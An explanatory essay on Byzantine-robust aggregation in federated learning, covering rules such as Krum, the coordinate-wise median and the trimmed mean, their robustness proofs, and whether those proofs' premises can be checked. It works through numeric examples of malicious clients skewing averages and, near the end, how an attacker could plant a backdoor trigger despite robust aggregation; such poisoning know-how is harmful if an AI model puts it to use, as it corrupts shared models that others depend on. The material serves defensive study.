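# The statistical premises of Byzantine-robust aggregation and whether they can be checked

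## Federated training, malicious clients and robust aggregation rules

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for mobile phones. Each phone, called a client, keeps its owner's photographs or typed messages, trains on them, and sends a central server only an update, which is a proposed change to the shared model. The server combines the updates but has no access to the data, so it cannot check how a client arrived at its update.

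Some clients may send false updates because their hardware is faulty, their local data are corrupt or an attacker controls the device. Researchers call such clients Byzantine, a term from fault-tolerant computing. The plainer name, "malicious client", means any client that may send anything, whether because of a fault or an attack.

An aggregation rule is the function the server uses to combine the clients' updates into a single update. Researchers have designed robust rules to limit the harm that a minority of malicious clients can do, and have proved theorems that bound this harm. Each theorem rests on premises about the honest clients and the number of malicious ones. It is evidence that a deployed system is safe only if those premises hold in that system, so it matters whether anyone can check them.

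### One round of training

A model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the model does on given data. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training computes the gradient, moves all the parameters a small step against it, and repeats.

Computing an exact gradient takes a pass over all the data. To save time, a client usually computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, which gives a stochastic gradient. Its average over many draws equals the exact gradient, but any single draw differs by some amount, and this variation is the noise in the estimate. Averaging over a batch divides the standard deviation by the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves the noise.

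In the scheme of McMahan and colleagues, the server starts each round by sending the current parameters to a random fraction of the clients. Each of these clients computes an update on its own data and returns it, and the server combines the updates to change the model. The update is a single gradient in the simplest version. McMahan and colleagues recommend another version, Federated Averaging, in which each client takes many steps on its own data before it reports back. This cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments. Most theorems on robust aggregation concern clients that send gradients, and they do not automatically apply to clients that take many local steps.

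Either way, the server takes an average weighted by the number of examples each client holds. McMahan and colleagues mention clients that send corrupted updates as a practical problem, but do not address it.

### What one malicious client can do to an average

A single malicious client can dictate the result of any such average. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this in two lines. Suppose that the server computes λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where Vᵢ is the update from client i and the weights λᵢ are any fixed numbers other than zero. Client n wants the result to be some vector U. It sends

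Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ,

the honest terms cancel, and U is what remains. The weights can be equal or not, so the result covers the weighted average of ordinary federated learning too.

If a model has one parameter and four honest clients send updates of 2, 3, 4 and 11, the average is 5. A fifth client can raise the average of all five to 25 by sending 5 × 25 − 20 = 105. It can instead move the model in the wrong direction by sending −45, which makes the average −5.

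To move the average exactly to its target, a malicious client must know what the others sent. Blanchard and colleagues assume it has this knowledge, knows the aggregation rule, and can collude with other malicious clients. This is a worst case, but a client that can't see the others' updates can still move the average as far as it likes, only less precisely. Averaging a random subset of the updates doesn't help either, as Chen, Su and Xu (2017) point out in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, because their attacker also knows the server's random choices. A filter for absurdly large values would stop the 105 in the example, but Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) note in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a few malicious clients can do significant damage with moderate values that are hard to detect.

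### Four robust rules

Let n be the number of clients, f the true number of malicious ones, and f̂ the number the operator sets the rule to tolerate. Papers usually write f for both, which hides the fact that the operator has to choose f̂ without knowing f.

For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values it received for each parameter and takes the middle one. For the trimmed mean, it discards the f̂ largest and f̂ smallest values of each parameter and averages the remaining n − 2f̂. Yin and colleagues analysed both rules, expressing the amount trimmed as a fraction of the clients.

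The geometric median treats each update as a single point in space and finds the point with the smallest sum of distances to all n updates. With only one parameter, it is the ordinary median. Chen and colleagues remark that minimising the sum of squared distances instead gives the plain average. Squaring gives remote updates a large influence on the average, whereas the geometric median uses unsquared distances. In Chen and colleagues' method, the server sorts the updates into groups, averages each group, and takes the geometric median of the group averages.

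Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects the client update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − f̂ − 2 nearest neighbours. If two updates tie, Krum selects the one from the client with the smaller identifier. The sum leaves out more distant updates because two colluding clients could defeat a rule that counted the distances to all the others. One would send a vector so remote that it shifted the centre of all the updates far from the honest ones, and the other would send a vector at that shifted centre and be selected. Krum requires 2f̂ + 2 < n.

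This example applies the rules to the numbers 2, 3, 4, 11 and 105, with f̂ = 1. The first four numbers are honest, and their average is 5.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 125 divided by 5 | 25 |
| Coordinate-wise median | middle value | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | drop 2 and 105, average 3, 4 and 11 | 6 |
| Krum | lowest score over two nearest neighbours | 3 |

Krum gives the update 2 a score of 5 and the others, in order, scores of 2, 5, 113 and 19,037. It selects 3, which has the lowest score because its two nearest neighbours are each one unit away.

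Two later papers, *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026), leave the f̂ furthest vectors out of Krum's score, where the original leaves out f̂ + 1. In the example, that change alone moves Krum's choice from 3 to 4. *Byzantine Machine Learning* also reports that practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

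### Three premises

Every robust rule in the table gives a result within 2 of the honest average, no matter how large the fifth number is. Small changes to the example show what this accuracy depends on.

If we subtract 4 from every number, the honest updates become −2, −1, 0 and 7, with an average of 1, and the malicious one becomes 101. Krum returns −1, so the model moves in the wrong direction. The error is still 2, but the honest average is now smaller while the scatter around it is unchanged. This is why the premise of small noise is needed. Honest updates must vary little, which for Krum means little relative to the length of the true gradient. Blanchard and colleagues state this condition explicitly in their theorem.

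The original numbers could also arise if the client that sent 105 is honest but has unusual data, and the malicious client is the one that sent 11. The rules use only the submitted numbers, so they still return 4, 6 and 3, but the honest average is now 28.5. This case violates the premise that honest clients hold similar data. Allouah and colleagues describe the same difficulty, that the server can confuse a malicious client with an honest one whose data are atypical. Noise and differences in data look alike in a single round, since an honest 105 could also come from an unlucky batch. Larger batches reduce noise, but a client with unusual data has an unusual gradient however much data it uses.

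Finally, suppose the client that sent 11 is also malicious and sends 105 instead. The trimmed mean with f̂ = 1 drops only one of the two 105s and returns about 37, against an honest average of 3. The median still returns 4, but a third malicious client would be enough to control it. The theorems therefore require that there be no more malicious clients than the rule can tolerate, and for rules with a setting f̂, the operator has to know the maximum number of malicious clients in advance.

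The early theorems took these premises in a strong form. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient. Yin and colleagues assume that every data point on every machine comes from the same distribution. These assumptions suit a data centre, where an operator can distribute the examples among machines at random. They conflict with federated learning almost by definition, because McMahan and colleagues list unrepresentative local data as one of its distinguishing properties. The data on a person's phone, for example, reflect that person's habits. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, also say that identical data rarely occur in federated learning. Their theorems, like most recent ones, instead assume that honest clients' gradients differ by no more than a stated amount. This premise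 is far more plausible, but it requires someone to specify that amount.

### A theorem as evidence

Engineers justify confidence in a critical system with an assurance argument, a structured case that the system has a stated property. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) describes such an argument as "a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim", with evidence supporting the lowest-level claims. For a federated system, the overall claim might be that no group of up to f̂ malicious clients can raise the model's error above a certain level.

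A robustness theorem is only conditional evidence for this claim. Its proof shows that the error stays below the bound if the premises hold, but not whether they hold among a particular set of phones or hospitals. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) treats such premises as side conditions, which are claims that a deductive step needs and that require their own evidence.

Other fields that use proofs in this way have the same rule. In aviation, *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, describes draft guidance that requires applicants who offer a formal proof about flight software to describe and justify every assumption behind it. The machine-checked security proofs of seL4, an operating-system kernel, include a well-known example of a proof with limited scope. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof that secrets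 do not leak is valid but covers only the channels in the hardware model, which does not include leaks through timing.

A proof for the version of Krum that leaves out f̂ vectors does not, without further argument, cover code that leaves out f̂ + 1.

An operator can support a premise by designing the system so that it holds, measuring it, bounding it from outside the training process, or stating it as an assumption.

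An operator can design training to require larger batches, which reduces the noise by a known factor, without learning anything about the clients' data. The amount of data each client holds limits the batch size, since a phone with 50 examples cannot average over 500. Making the clients' data similar is harder. Randomly shuffling the data among clients would do it, but that requires moving the data, which federated learning is designed to avoid.

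The server can compute how far apart all n updates lie, but it cannot compute this for the honest updates alone because it does not know which f are malicious. Bloomfield and Rushby ask that evidence discriminate between a claim and its negation. The measured spread does this badly if malicious clients can help to produce a reassuring figure.

A bound based on outside facts, which the updates cannot alter, avoids that problem. Chen and colleagues, for example, assume that the server knows the maximum number of malicious clients, reasoning that an operator can estimate it from records of past system failures. This assumption is reasonable for hardware faults but much weaker for deliberate attacks, since the past year's failure rate gives little idea of how many devices an attacker will take over in the next.

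The remaining option is to declare the premise as an assumption, which SCSC defines as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" that must be valid for the claim to be valid. Declaring the premise does not support it, but does make the claim conditional. "The model withstands one malicious client in five" becomes "the model withstands one malicious client in five if the honest clients' data are alike". A reviewer who knows that the clients are a children's hospital and four nursing homes can then object that their data are not alike.

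## What the theorems promise

A guarantee of robust federated training combines a property of the aggregation rule with a convergence theorem. The property is that, for any n input vectors, the rule's output lies within a stated distance of the honest vectors' average. This depends only on the rule's formula, so one proof covers every deployment. The convergence theorem bounds how far the trained model ends up from the one honest training would aim for, and it depends on facts about the clients. People use "robust" for both, so it is easy to mistake a proof about a rule for a proof about a trained model.

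### A definition that presupposes identical clients

Blanchard and colleagues set an early standard for rules, (α,f)-Byzantine resilience. It keeps their assumption that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient g, and allows up to f further vectors of any kind. If F is the rule's output and E denotes the average over the random draws, the rule is resilient when

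⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖g‖² > 0,

where α is an angle below 90 degrees. The left side is an inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. The condition therefore means that the average step goes downhill. A second condition limits the output's moments up to the fourth, so that the rule cannot occasionally return an enormous vector.

This definition assumes identically distributed data. Two hospitals with different patients have different exact gradients, so there is no single distribution to draw from and no single g to compare with. The value of α can also vary for a given rule. For Krum, sin α is proportional to the noise-to-gradient ratio, so the same code can satisfy the definition early in training and fail it later.

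### A property that holds for any vectors

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, removed the distribution from the definition. They require the distance between the output and the average of the honest vectors to be at most λ times the largest distance between any two honest vectors. Anyone can verify this without running the training, because the criterion does not depend on how the vectors arose. Comparative gradient elimination, a published rule that discards the longest vectors, does not satisfy it. Centred clipping, another published rule, shortens vectors that stray from a reference point. It may satisfy the criterion only approximately, and it needs prior knowledge of the noise.

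In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues replaced the largest distance with the variance and obtained the definition that most recent theorems use. A rule F is (f,κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ × (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖².

Here x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S, κ is the robustness coefficient, and the expression after κ is the variance of the vectors around x̄_S. The inequality has to hold for every possible S because the server cannot identify which n − f clients are honest. It assumes that at most f clients are malicious, where f is also the number the rule is set to tolerate. It does not assume any distribution, any similarity between clients or any limit on noise.

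Such a guarantee can hold and still be of little use, as the updates 2, 3, 4, 11 and 105 from the earlier example show. If the client that sent 105 is malicious, the honest average is 5 and the honest variance is 12.5. For the trimmed mean with five clients and f = 1, κ is at most 8/3, so the result must lie within 5.8 of the honest average. The result is 6, an error of 1. If 105 is honest and 11 is malicious, the honest average is 28.5 and the honest variance is about 1,951. The inequality still holds, but it now allows an error of up to 72. The actual error is 22.5.

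Using the variance also gave much smaller error bounds for some rules. Farhadkhani and colleagues' coefficients for the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean grow with the number of clients or of parameters. For the median in a large model with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, their analysis bounds the error at about 10.5 times the largest honest distance. The later analysis lowers this bound to 1.6 times that distance.

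### How small the coefficient can be

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues prove this with an example that works for any n and f. In the case of five clients and f = 1, four clients send 0 and one sends 1. If the four zeros are the honest updates, their variance is zero, so by definition the rule must output exactly 0. But if one of the zeros is malicious and the 1 is honest, the honest average is 1/4, the honest variance is 3/16, and the squared error of outputting 0 is 1/16. The ratio of error to variance is then 1/3, which equals f/(n − 2f).

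In this example, any rule that meets the definition ignores the client that sent 1, even though that client may be honest and have unusual data. The rule can therefore be wrong even when nobody attacks. If all five clients are honest, their average is 0.2, but the rule still returns 0. Ruan and colleagues cite a general result of this kind, that a robust rule's squared error can reach f/(n − f) times the variance even when every client is honest.

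The table gives the best proven bounds on κ from *Fixing by Mixing* and from Bareilles and colleagues. The last two columns give their values for 100 clients, 10 of them malicious. Krum here is the version that leaves out the f furthest vectors.

| Rule | κ is at most | Upper bound, n = 100, f = 10 | Lower bound, n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.84 | 0.125 |
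| MultiKrum, averaging n − f updates | (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))²/(n − 2f) | 2.62 | 0.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 5.06 | 1 |
| Geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 5.06 | 1 |
| Krum | (√2 + 1)²(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 6.56 | 1.20 |

The trimmed mean's coefficient falls towards zero as the share of malicious clients does, but the coefficients of Krum and both medians do not. Suppose that 50 honest clients send −1, another 50 send 1, and one malicious client sends 1. The honest average is 0 and the honest variance is 1. The median is 1, because the malicious client breaks the tie, and the geometric median and Krum also return 1. One attacker among 101 clients has therefore caused an error of one honest standard deviation in all three, while the trimmed mean returns about 0.01.

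Bareilles and colleagues added the MultiKrum row in February 2026. They define κ* as the smallest coefficient for which a rule satisfies the inequality, and bound it from both sides. MultiKrum's upper bound equals Krum's when the rule averages only a few updates, and falls as it averages more. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, the bound is lower than Krum's once MultiKrum averages at least 39 updates. Bareilles and colleagues describe this as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although Farhadkhani and colleagues had already covered an adapted version under the older criterion. The new result is still an improvement, because converting a bound under that criterion into a κ introduces a factor that grows with the number of clients.

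They also show that MultiKrum cannot reach the theoretical optimum. When n > 3f, its κ* is at least 4f/(n − 2f), four times the minimum for any rule. The construction amounts to an attack in which one honest client sends −1, three send 0, and the malicious client sends 0.99, nearly mirroring the −1. The malicious update is slightly nearer to the zeros than the −1 is, so MultiKrum drops the −1 and averages the other four. It returns about 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25.

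The exact κ* of the trimmed mean and of both medians is still an open problem. Any choice of input vectors gives a lower bound on κ*, so a test can refute a claimed coefficient, but only a proof covering all inputs can confirm one.

Allouah and colleagues propose nearest neighbour mixing as a general way to lower κ. Before aggregation, the server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, including itself. If the original rule has coefficient κ, the combination's coefficient is at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). With one malicious client among 100, mixing lowers the bound for the median from 4.1 to 0.41. With ten, mixing raises it slightly, from 5.06 to 5.4. Mixing improves how the bound scales as f/n shrinks, but at realistic values the constants can cancel this improvement. Mixing still helped considerably in their experiments, even with the trimmed mean, whose κ already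 has the best possible order. They suspect that a worst-case coefficient does not reflect all of the benefit.

### From the rule to the trained model

A theorem can guarantee something about a trained model only if it bounds the variance on the right side of the definition. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) does this for robust gradient descent, in which each honest client sends its exact gradient, rather than a stochastic one, and the server applies the aggregation rule.

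Let Q(θ) be the average loss of the honest clients when the model's parameters are θ, and let ∇Q(θ) be its gradient. The theorem assumes the following:

- Q is L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved.
- The rule is (f,κ)-robust, and at most f clients are malicious.
- The honest clients satisfy (G,B)-dissimilarity: the variance of their exact gradients is at most G² + B²‖∇Q(θ)‖².
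- κB² is less than 1.

With steps of size 1/L, the model's parameters θ₀, θ₁, … over T rounds then satisfy

(1/T) Σₜ ‖∇Q(θₜ)‖² ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2L(Q(θ₀) − Q*)/((1 − κB²)T),

where Q* is the lowest possible value of Q. The last term shrinks as training goes on. The term κG²/(1 − κB²) does not, and is the error floor.

The proof is short enough to show where each premise enters. Write Rₜ for the rule's output in round t. Smoothness limits how much the loss can curve upwards over one step, and with a step of size 1/L it gives

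Q(θₜ₊₁) ≤ Q(θₜ) − (1/2L)‖∇Q(θₜ)‖² + (1/2L)‖Rₜ − ∇Q(θₜ)‖².

The middle term is the progress that an honest step would make, and the last is the damage from aggregation error. The derivation has not yet used any premise about malicious clients. A step smaller than 1/L slows training but leaves the floor unchanged, so an operator can safely overestimate L.

Next, because the honest clients' exact gradients average to ∇Q(θₜ), the rule's robustness implies that ‖Rₜ − ∇Q(θₜ)‖² is at most κ times the variance of those gradients. This step requires at most f malicious clients. With more than f, no set of n − f clients is entirely honest, and the definition of robustness doesn't bound the rule's distance from the honest average.

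The similarity of the clients' data then limits the variance, and the damage is at most κG² + κB²‖∇Q(θₜ)‖². The paper assumes (G,B)-dissimilarity for all possible parameters, but the argument uses it only at the models that training passes through. Substituting gives

Q(θₜ₊₁) ≤ Q(θₜ) − (1/2L)[(1 − κB²)‖∇Q(θₜ)‖² − κG²].

When ‖∇Q(θₜ)‖² exceeds κG²/(1 − κB²), the bracket is positive and the loss is certain to fall. Below that value, malicious clients may cancel all further progress. If κB² were 1 or more, the permitted damage would grow at least as fast as the gradient, and no gradient would be large enough to guarantee progress. Summing the inequality over all T rounds and rearranging gives the theorem.

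This proof does not need to assume small noise, because the clients send exact gradients. It instead assumes that every client can make a full pass over its data in each round.

The theorem requires κB² < 1, so the largest B² it allows depends on the aggregation rule. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, the proven coefficients require B² to be below 1.19 for the trimmed mean, 0.38 for MultiKrum, 0.20 for either median and 0.15 for Krum. For a rule with the smallest possible κ, the limit would be 8. Training may still succeed above these limits, but the theorem no longer applies. The floor also rises steeply as B² approaches the limit. At B² = 0.1, it is 0.92 G² for the trimmed mean and 10.3 G² for the median.

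For that ideal κ, the condition is equivalent to f/n < 1/(2 + B²). Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error once f/n reaches this breakdown point. They knew of no rule with exactly the ideal coefficient, so the guarantees for real rules hold only when f/n is well below the breakdown point.

The theorem bounds an average over all rounds, but an operator has to deliver one model. At least one round must do as well as the average, though the server cannot tell which because it does not know ∇Q. *Fixing by Mixing* solves this for B = 0 by having the server return the model for which the rule's output had the smallest norm. The floor for that model is 4κG², four times the floor for the average.

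### Noise and momentum

Clients that send stochastic gradients bring the noise premise back, because the rule's error depends on the total spread of the updates. In April 2026 Ruan and colleagues extended the theorem to this case, assuming that each honest client's gradient is correct on average, that its variance is at most σ², and that different clients' noise is independent. Up to a constant factor, the floor becomes

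(κσ² + κG²)/(1 − κB²).

Their bound contains a second noise term, proportional to σ² divided by the number of honest clients. This is the ordinary noise of averaging, and it vanishes as the step size shrinks. Smaller steps do not reduce κσ². Having more clients does not reduce it either, because malicious clients can exploit the spread of individual updates however many clients there are. Larger batches do reduce it, because they reduce σ².

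The theorem also requires a stricter limit on κB² than 1, and that limit depends on the step size. If steps are at most 0.1/L, for example, κB² has to be below 0.5. The limit approaches 1 only as the steps become very small.

Local momentum removes κσ² from the floor. Instead of its latest gradient g, each client sends a running average m, which it updates in every round as

m ← βm + (1 − β)g,

with β between 0 and 1. Noise from different rounds largely cancels in this average. Farhadkhani and colleagues, who proved the benefit for clients with identical data, observe that the honest clients' momenta move towards one another as training proceeds. The price is that m contains old gradients, computed at earlier models, so it is no longer an unbiased estimate of the current one. Ruan and colleagues' proof handles this by tying β to the step size, so that the average covers more rounds as the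 steps get smaller and the model changes less between them.

Momentum cannot remove κG², because differences between clients' data persist from round to round. Ruan and colleagues illustrate when momentum helps by training a small network on MNIST handwritten digits, with 17 clients and no attack. With batches of 64 and very different data, momentum had a negligible effect, and the robust rules stayed noticeably behind plain averaging. With single-example batches and similar data, momentum brought the robust rules from much worse than averaging to about as good.

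All of these theorems assume that every honest client reports in every round, but McMahan and colleagues' server selects only a random fraction of clients each round. A phone that takes part once a week would send a momentum built from gradients that are weeks old, and the proofs do not cover that case.

Ruan and colleagues also prove that the floors are tight. For any κ, G and B with κB² < 1, they construct a learning problem and an (f,κ)-robust rule for which the final error is at least of order κG²/(1 − κB²), with or without momentum. A similar construction without momentum gives a lower bound of order κσ²/(1 − κB²). In both cases, they design the rule to err in a harmful direction in every round, by as much as its κ allows. The constructions show that κ alone cannot guarantee a lower order of error, but they do not show that the median or the trimmed mean ever performs this badly. A better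 guarantee for those rules would need a smaller proven κ or a proof that also uses other properties of the rule.

### What the bound leaves open

An assurance argument requires a limit on the model's error, but the convergence theorem instead bounds the squared length of a gradient. A short gradient means the model is near a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the honest clients' average loss. That point may be a good minimum, a poor one, or a saddle, from which the loss still falls in some directions.

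The bound on the gradient also gives a bound on the loss if Q satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires that 2μ(Q(θ) − Q*) ≤ ‖∇Q(θ)‖² for some positive μ. A small gradient then implies a loss close to the minimum, and the floor on the excess loss is κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)). Least-squares regression satisfies this condition, but the losses of neural networks need not.

Even where the conversion works, the resulting bound can be too large to use. Allouah and colleagues compared a version of this bound with actual training on a least-squares problem with 20 honest clients, where they could compute L and μ exactly. The bound followed the shape of the measured error, but it exceeded the loss of the untrained model once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. They attribute this to the constants in the proof.

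Q measures loss on the honest clients' training data, but a user cares about new data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues study this gap in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2026). They ask how much the trained model's loss on any one example can change when a single honest training example changes, because a model with low sensitivity does about as well on new data as on its training data. For convex losses and no malicious clients, this sensitivity is inversely proportional to the total number of training examples. Malicious clients add a term proportional to √κ, which more data does not reduce.

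They also find that the added term depends on the kind of attack. If the malicious clients follow the protocol and corrupt only their own data, the term is of order f/(n − f). If they can send anything and make up at least a third of the clients, the term is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)) for the rule the paper analyses. With 40 malicious clients among 100, these expressions are 0.67 and 1.41. In the proof of the lower bound, the malicious clients watch the honest updates and change their behaviour as soon as one example differs. Clients that only corrupt their data in advance cannot do this. Boudou and colleagues have no comparable lower bound for when malicious clients make up less than a third of the total. Earlier theorems give similar guarantees on training loss against both kinds of attack, so this difference does not appear in an analysis of training loss alone.

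The average in Q can hide a client that the model serves badly. At an exact stationary point, the honest clients' gradients sum to zero, and their mean squared length is at most G², whatever the value of B. With 90 honest clients, one of them could have a gradient more than nine times as long as G, so a different model could suit that client much better. Robust rules make this outcome more likely than plain averaging does, because they discount updates far from the rest. The model could therefore serve a hospital with unusual patients poorly even when every premise holds and the bound is satisfied.

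Finally, the theorem does not rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger with a chosen input. An attacker might train a model to read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever a particular sticker is on it. If no honest client has a picture of that sticker, the behaviour need not change the honest clients' loss. In each round, the guarantee allows malicious clients to move the rule's output by up to √κ times the honest spread, and an attacker can use this movement to change the model where honest data give no information.

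## Noise that is small beside the gradient

The theorems on momentum in the previous section allow noise of any finite size, but the original theorem about Krum requires honest gradient estimates to scatter very little compared with the length of the gradient they estimate. Several later rules have a similar requirement. When researchers measured the noise while training image classifiers, it was too large to meet MultiKrum's requirement even with the largest batches they tried.

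### The condition for Krum and for the median

Blanchard and colleagues write g for the true gradient, d for the number of parameters, and dσ² for the average squared distance between an honest estimate and g. Here σ is the noise per parameter, so √d·σ is the standard deviation of the whole estimate. (In the previous section, σ alone stood for that total.) They prove that Krum is (α,f)-Byzantine resilient if 2f + 2 < n and

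η(n,f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖,

where

η(n,f) = √( 2 [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ] ).

Dividing by ‖g‖ shows that the noise-to-gradient ratio must be below 1/η. With 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, the fraction is 296/10 and η is √91.2, or about 9.55, so the ratio must be below 0.105, about a tenth. The limit is 0.154 with one malicious client and 0.035 with eight, the most that Krum allows among 20.

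The two parts of η come from the two kinds of update that Krum can select. If it selects an honest update, the proof bounds the error by the sum of the errors of all n − f honest clients, which gives the first part. If it selects a malicious one, that update must have a score no higher than any honest client's. An honest client's score leaves out f + 1 of the other updates. At most f of those can be malicious, so at least one honest update lies farther away than every neighbour the score counts. Distances between honest updates therefore bound the honest score, and so the distance from the malicious update to the true gradient. This second bound gives the fraction in η.

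The coordinate-wise median has a weaker condition with a shorter proof. If fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the median of each parameter lies between the lowest and the highest honest value. Its squared error is then at most the sum of the squared errors of all n − f honest values. Adding this up over the parameters gives the condition

√(n − f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖.

With 16 honest clients, the ratio has to be below 0.25.

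An operator can lower the ratio by asking for larger batches, because using b examples per batch divides it by √b. If the ratio for a single example is r, Krum needs a batch of more than (rη)² examples. The table gives approximate batch sizes for 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, and three assumed values of r.

| Ratio for a single example | Batch needed for Krum | Batch needed for the median |
|---|---|---|
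| 3 | 820 | 144 |
| 10 | 9,100 | 1,600 |
| 30 | 82,000 | 14,400 |

A phone with 500 photographs cannot supply a batch of 9,100, though a data centre can. Drawing the same photographs repeatedly does not help, because the gradient over all 500 still differs from g by a fixed amount.

### Why the condition fails near a stationary point

The ratio of noise to gradient changes during training because the gradient does. Consider a model with one parameter w that learns the mean of a distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The loss on an example x is ½(w − x)², so the size of the true gradient is the distance from w to the mean. The noise in a single-example gradient has a standard deviation of 1 for every w, and a batch of 100 reduces it to 0.1. With 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, Krum's condition holds only while w is more than 0.955 from the mean, and the median's only while w is more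 than 0.4 from it. The ratio grows without bound as w approaches the mean. Halving either threshold distance requires a batch four times as large.

The same thing happens in any problem where noise remains at a stationary point. Blanchard and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes the condition at every possible model, including those where ‖g‖ = 0, where it can hold only if σ is also zero. On that assumption, they prove that the gradient converges to zero, but they interpret the result more cautiously, as a guarantee that training reaches a basin where ‖g‖ is at most η·√d·σ. Inside the basin, malicious clients can exploit the noise to bias Krum's choice. Farhadkhani and colleagues call the premise "vanishing variance" and list it among the assumptions that are often violated in practice.

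Noise vanishes at a model that fits every example perfectly, because each example's gradient is zero there. In linear regression without measurement error, for example, the noise and the gradient both shrink in proportion to the distance from the optimum. If such a problem has 99 independent standard normal inputs, the single-example ratio is 10 at every model, so a batch of slightly more than 9,120 examples would satisfy Krum's condition throughout training. Large neural networks can come close to fitting their training data perfectly, but the ratio stays below the limit only if the noise shrinks at least as fast as the gradient.

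### Measured ratios

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault report in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) that two attacks have often kept models from fitting even their training data despite robust aggregation. They identify the need for a low noise-to-gradient ratio as the main weakness of existing defences.

In *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019) measured the average ratio over the first 100 steps of training, for several batch sizes up to 256. Their system, LiuBei, is designed to withstand malicious servers as well as malicious clients. It assumes that all honest clients draw their examples from one common distribution, which is the most favourable case for the premise because honest updates then differ only through random sampling. They compared the measured ratio with the limits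 for MultiKrum and minimum diameter averaging (MDA) at f = 1 and f = 5. MDA finds the n − f updates that lie closest together and averages them.

The measured ratio was above MultiKrum's limit even with batches of 256. The reported limit for 18 clients, 5 of them malicious, is 0.08, which agrees with 1/η. MDA did better. Batches of 32 were enough for f = 1, but even 256 was too small for f = 5. MDA also requires a lot of computation, because in its basic form the server must compare every possible group of n − f updates. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, there are about 17 trillion groups.

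The shortfall can be estimated from a formula in a later paper on MDA, which puts MDA's limit at (n − f)/(√8·f), or 0.92 for 18 clients and f = 5. If LiuBei's limit was similar, the ratio at a batch size of 256 was more than ten times MultiKrum's limit. Reducing the ratio to that limit by increasing the batch size alone would take more than 30,000 examples per client per step.

The limit is also probably easier to meet in the first 100 steps than later, because gradients tend to be large early in training. Even an average below the limit would not show that every step met it. These were small academic image tasks, so the numbers may not apply to other models.

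El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis also tested MDA against an attack that shifts every parameter slightly, keeping the malicious updates within the scatter of the honest ones. With 8 malicious clients among 20, accuracy fell from 67% to about 40%. They attribute the loss to the violated variance condition. Larger batches reduced the damage, which supports that explanation, but they also improved accuracy per step without an attack.

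### What a failed condition means

The condition is sufficient for resilience, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, and add that the condition was the only existing way to test in theory whether a rule is resilient, because the literature has no necessary conditions. A run that violates the condition therefore loses its guarantee but may still succeed.

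η is probably far too strict. Even with no attackers (f = 0), the formula requires a ratio below 0.158 for 20 clients. The limit also becomes harder to meet as honest clients join. With 4 malicious clients, it falls from 0.105 to 0.048 as the total grows from 20 to 200, because the proof adds up the errors of all the honest clients, although Krum selects only one update. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, a 2021 follow-up on privacy, still used the same formula.

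The robustness coefficient κ from the previous section gives a weaker condition. The average of the honest updates is itself an unbiased estimate of g, and a rule with coefficient κ stays within √κ honest standard deviations of that average. If F is the rule's output, it follows that

‖E F − g‖ ≤ √κ · √d · σ,

and a ratio below 1/√κ is enough for resilience. For 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, the proven coefficients put this limit at 0.36 for Krum, 0.375 for the median and 0.61 for the trimmed mean. A client with a single-example ratio of 10 would then need a batch of about 780 for Krum instead of 9,100. The result for Krum applies to the version that leaves out f vectors.

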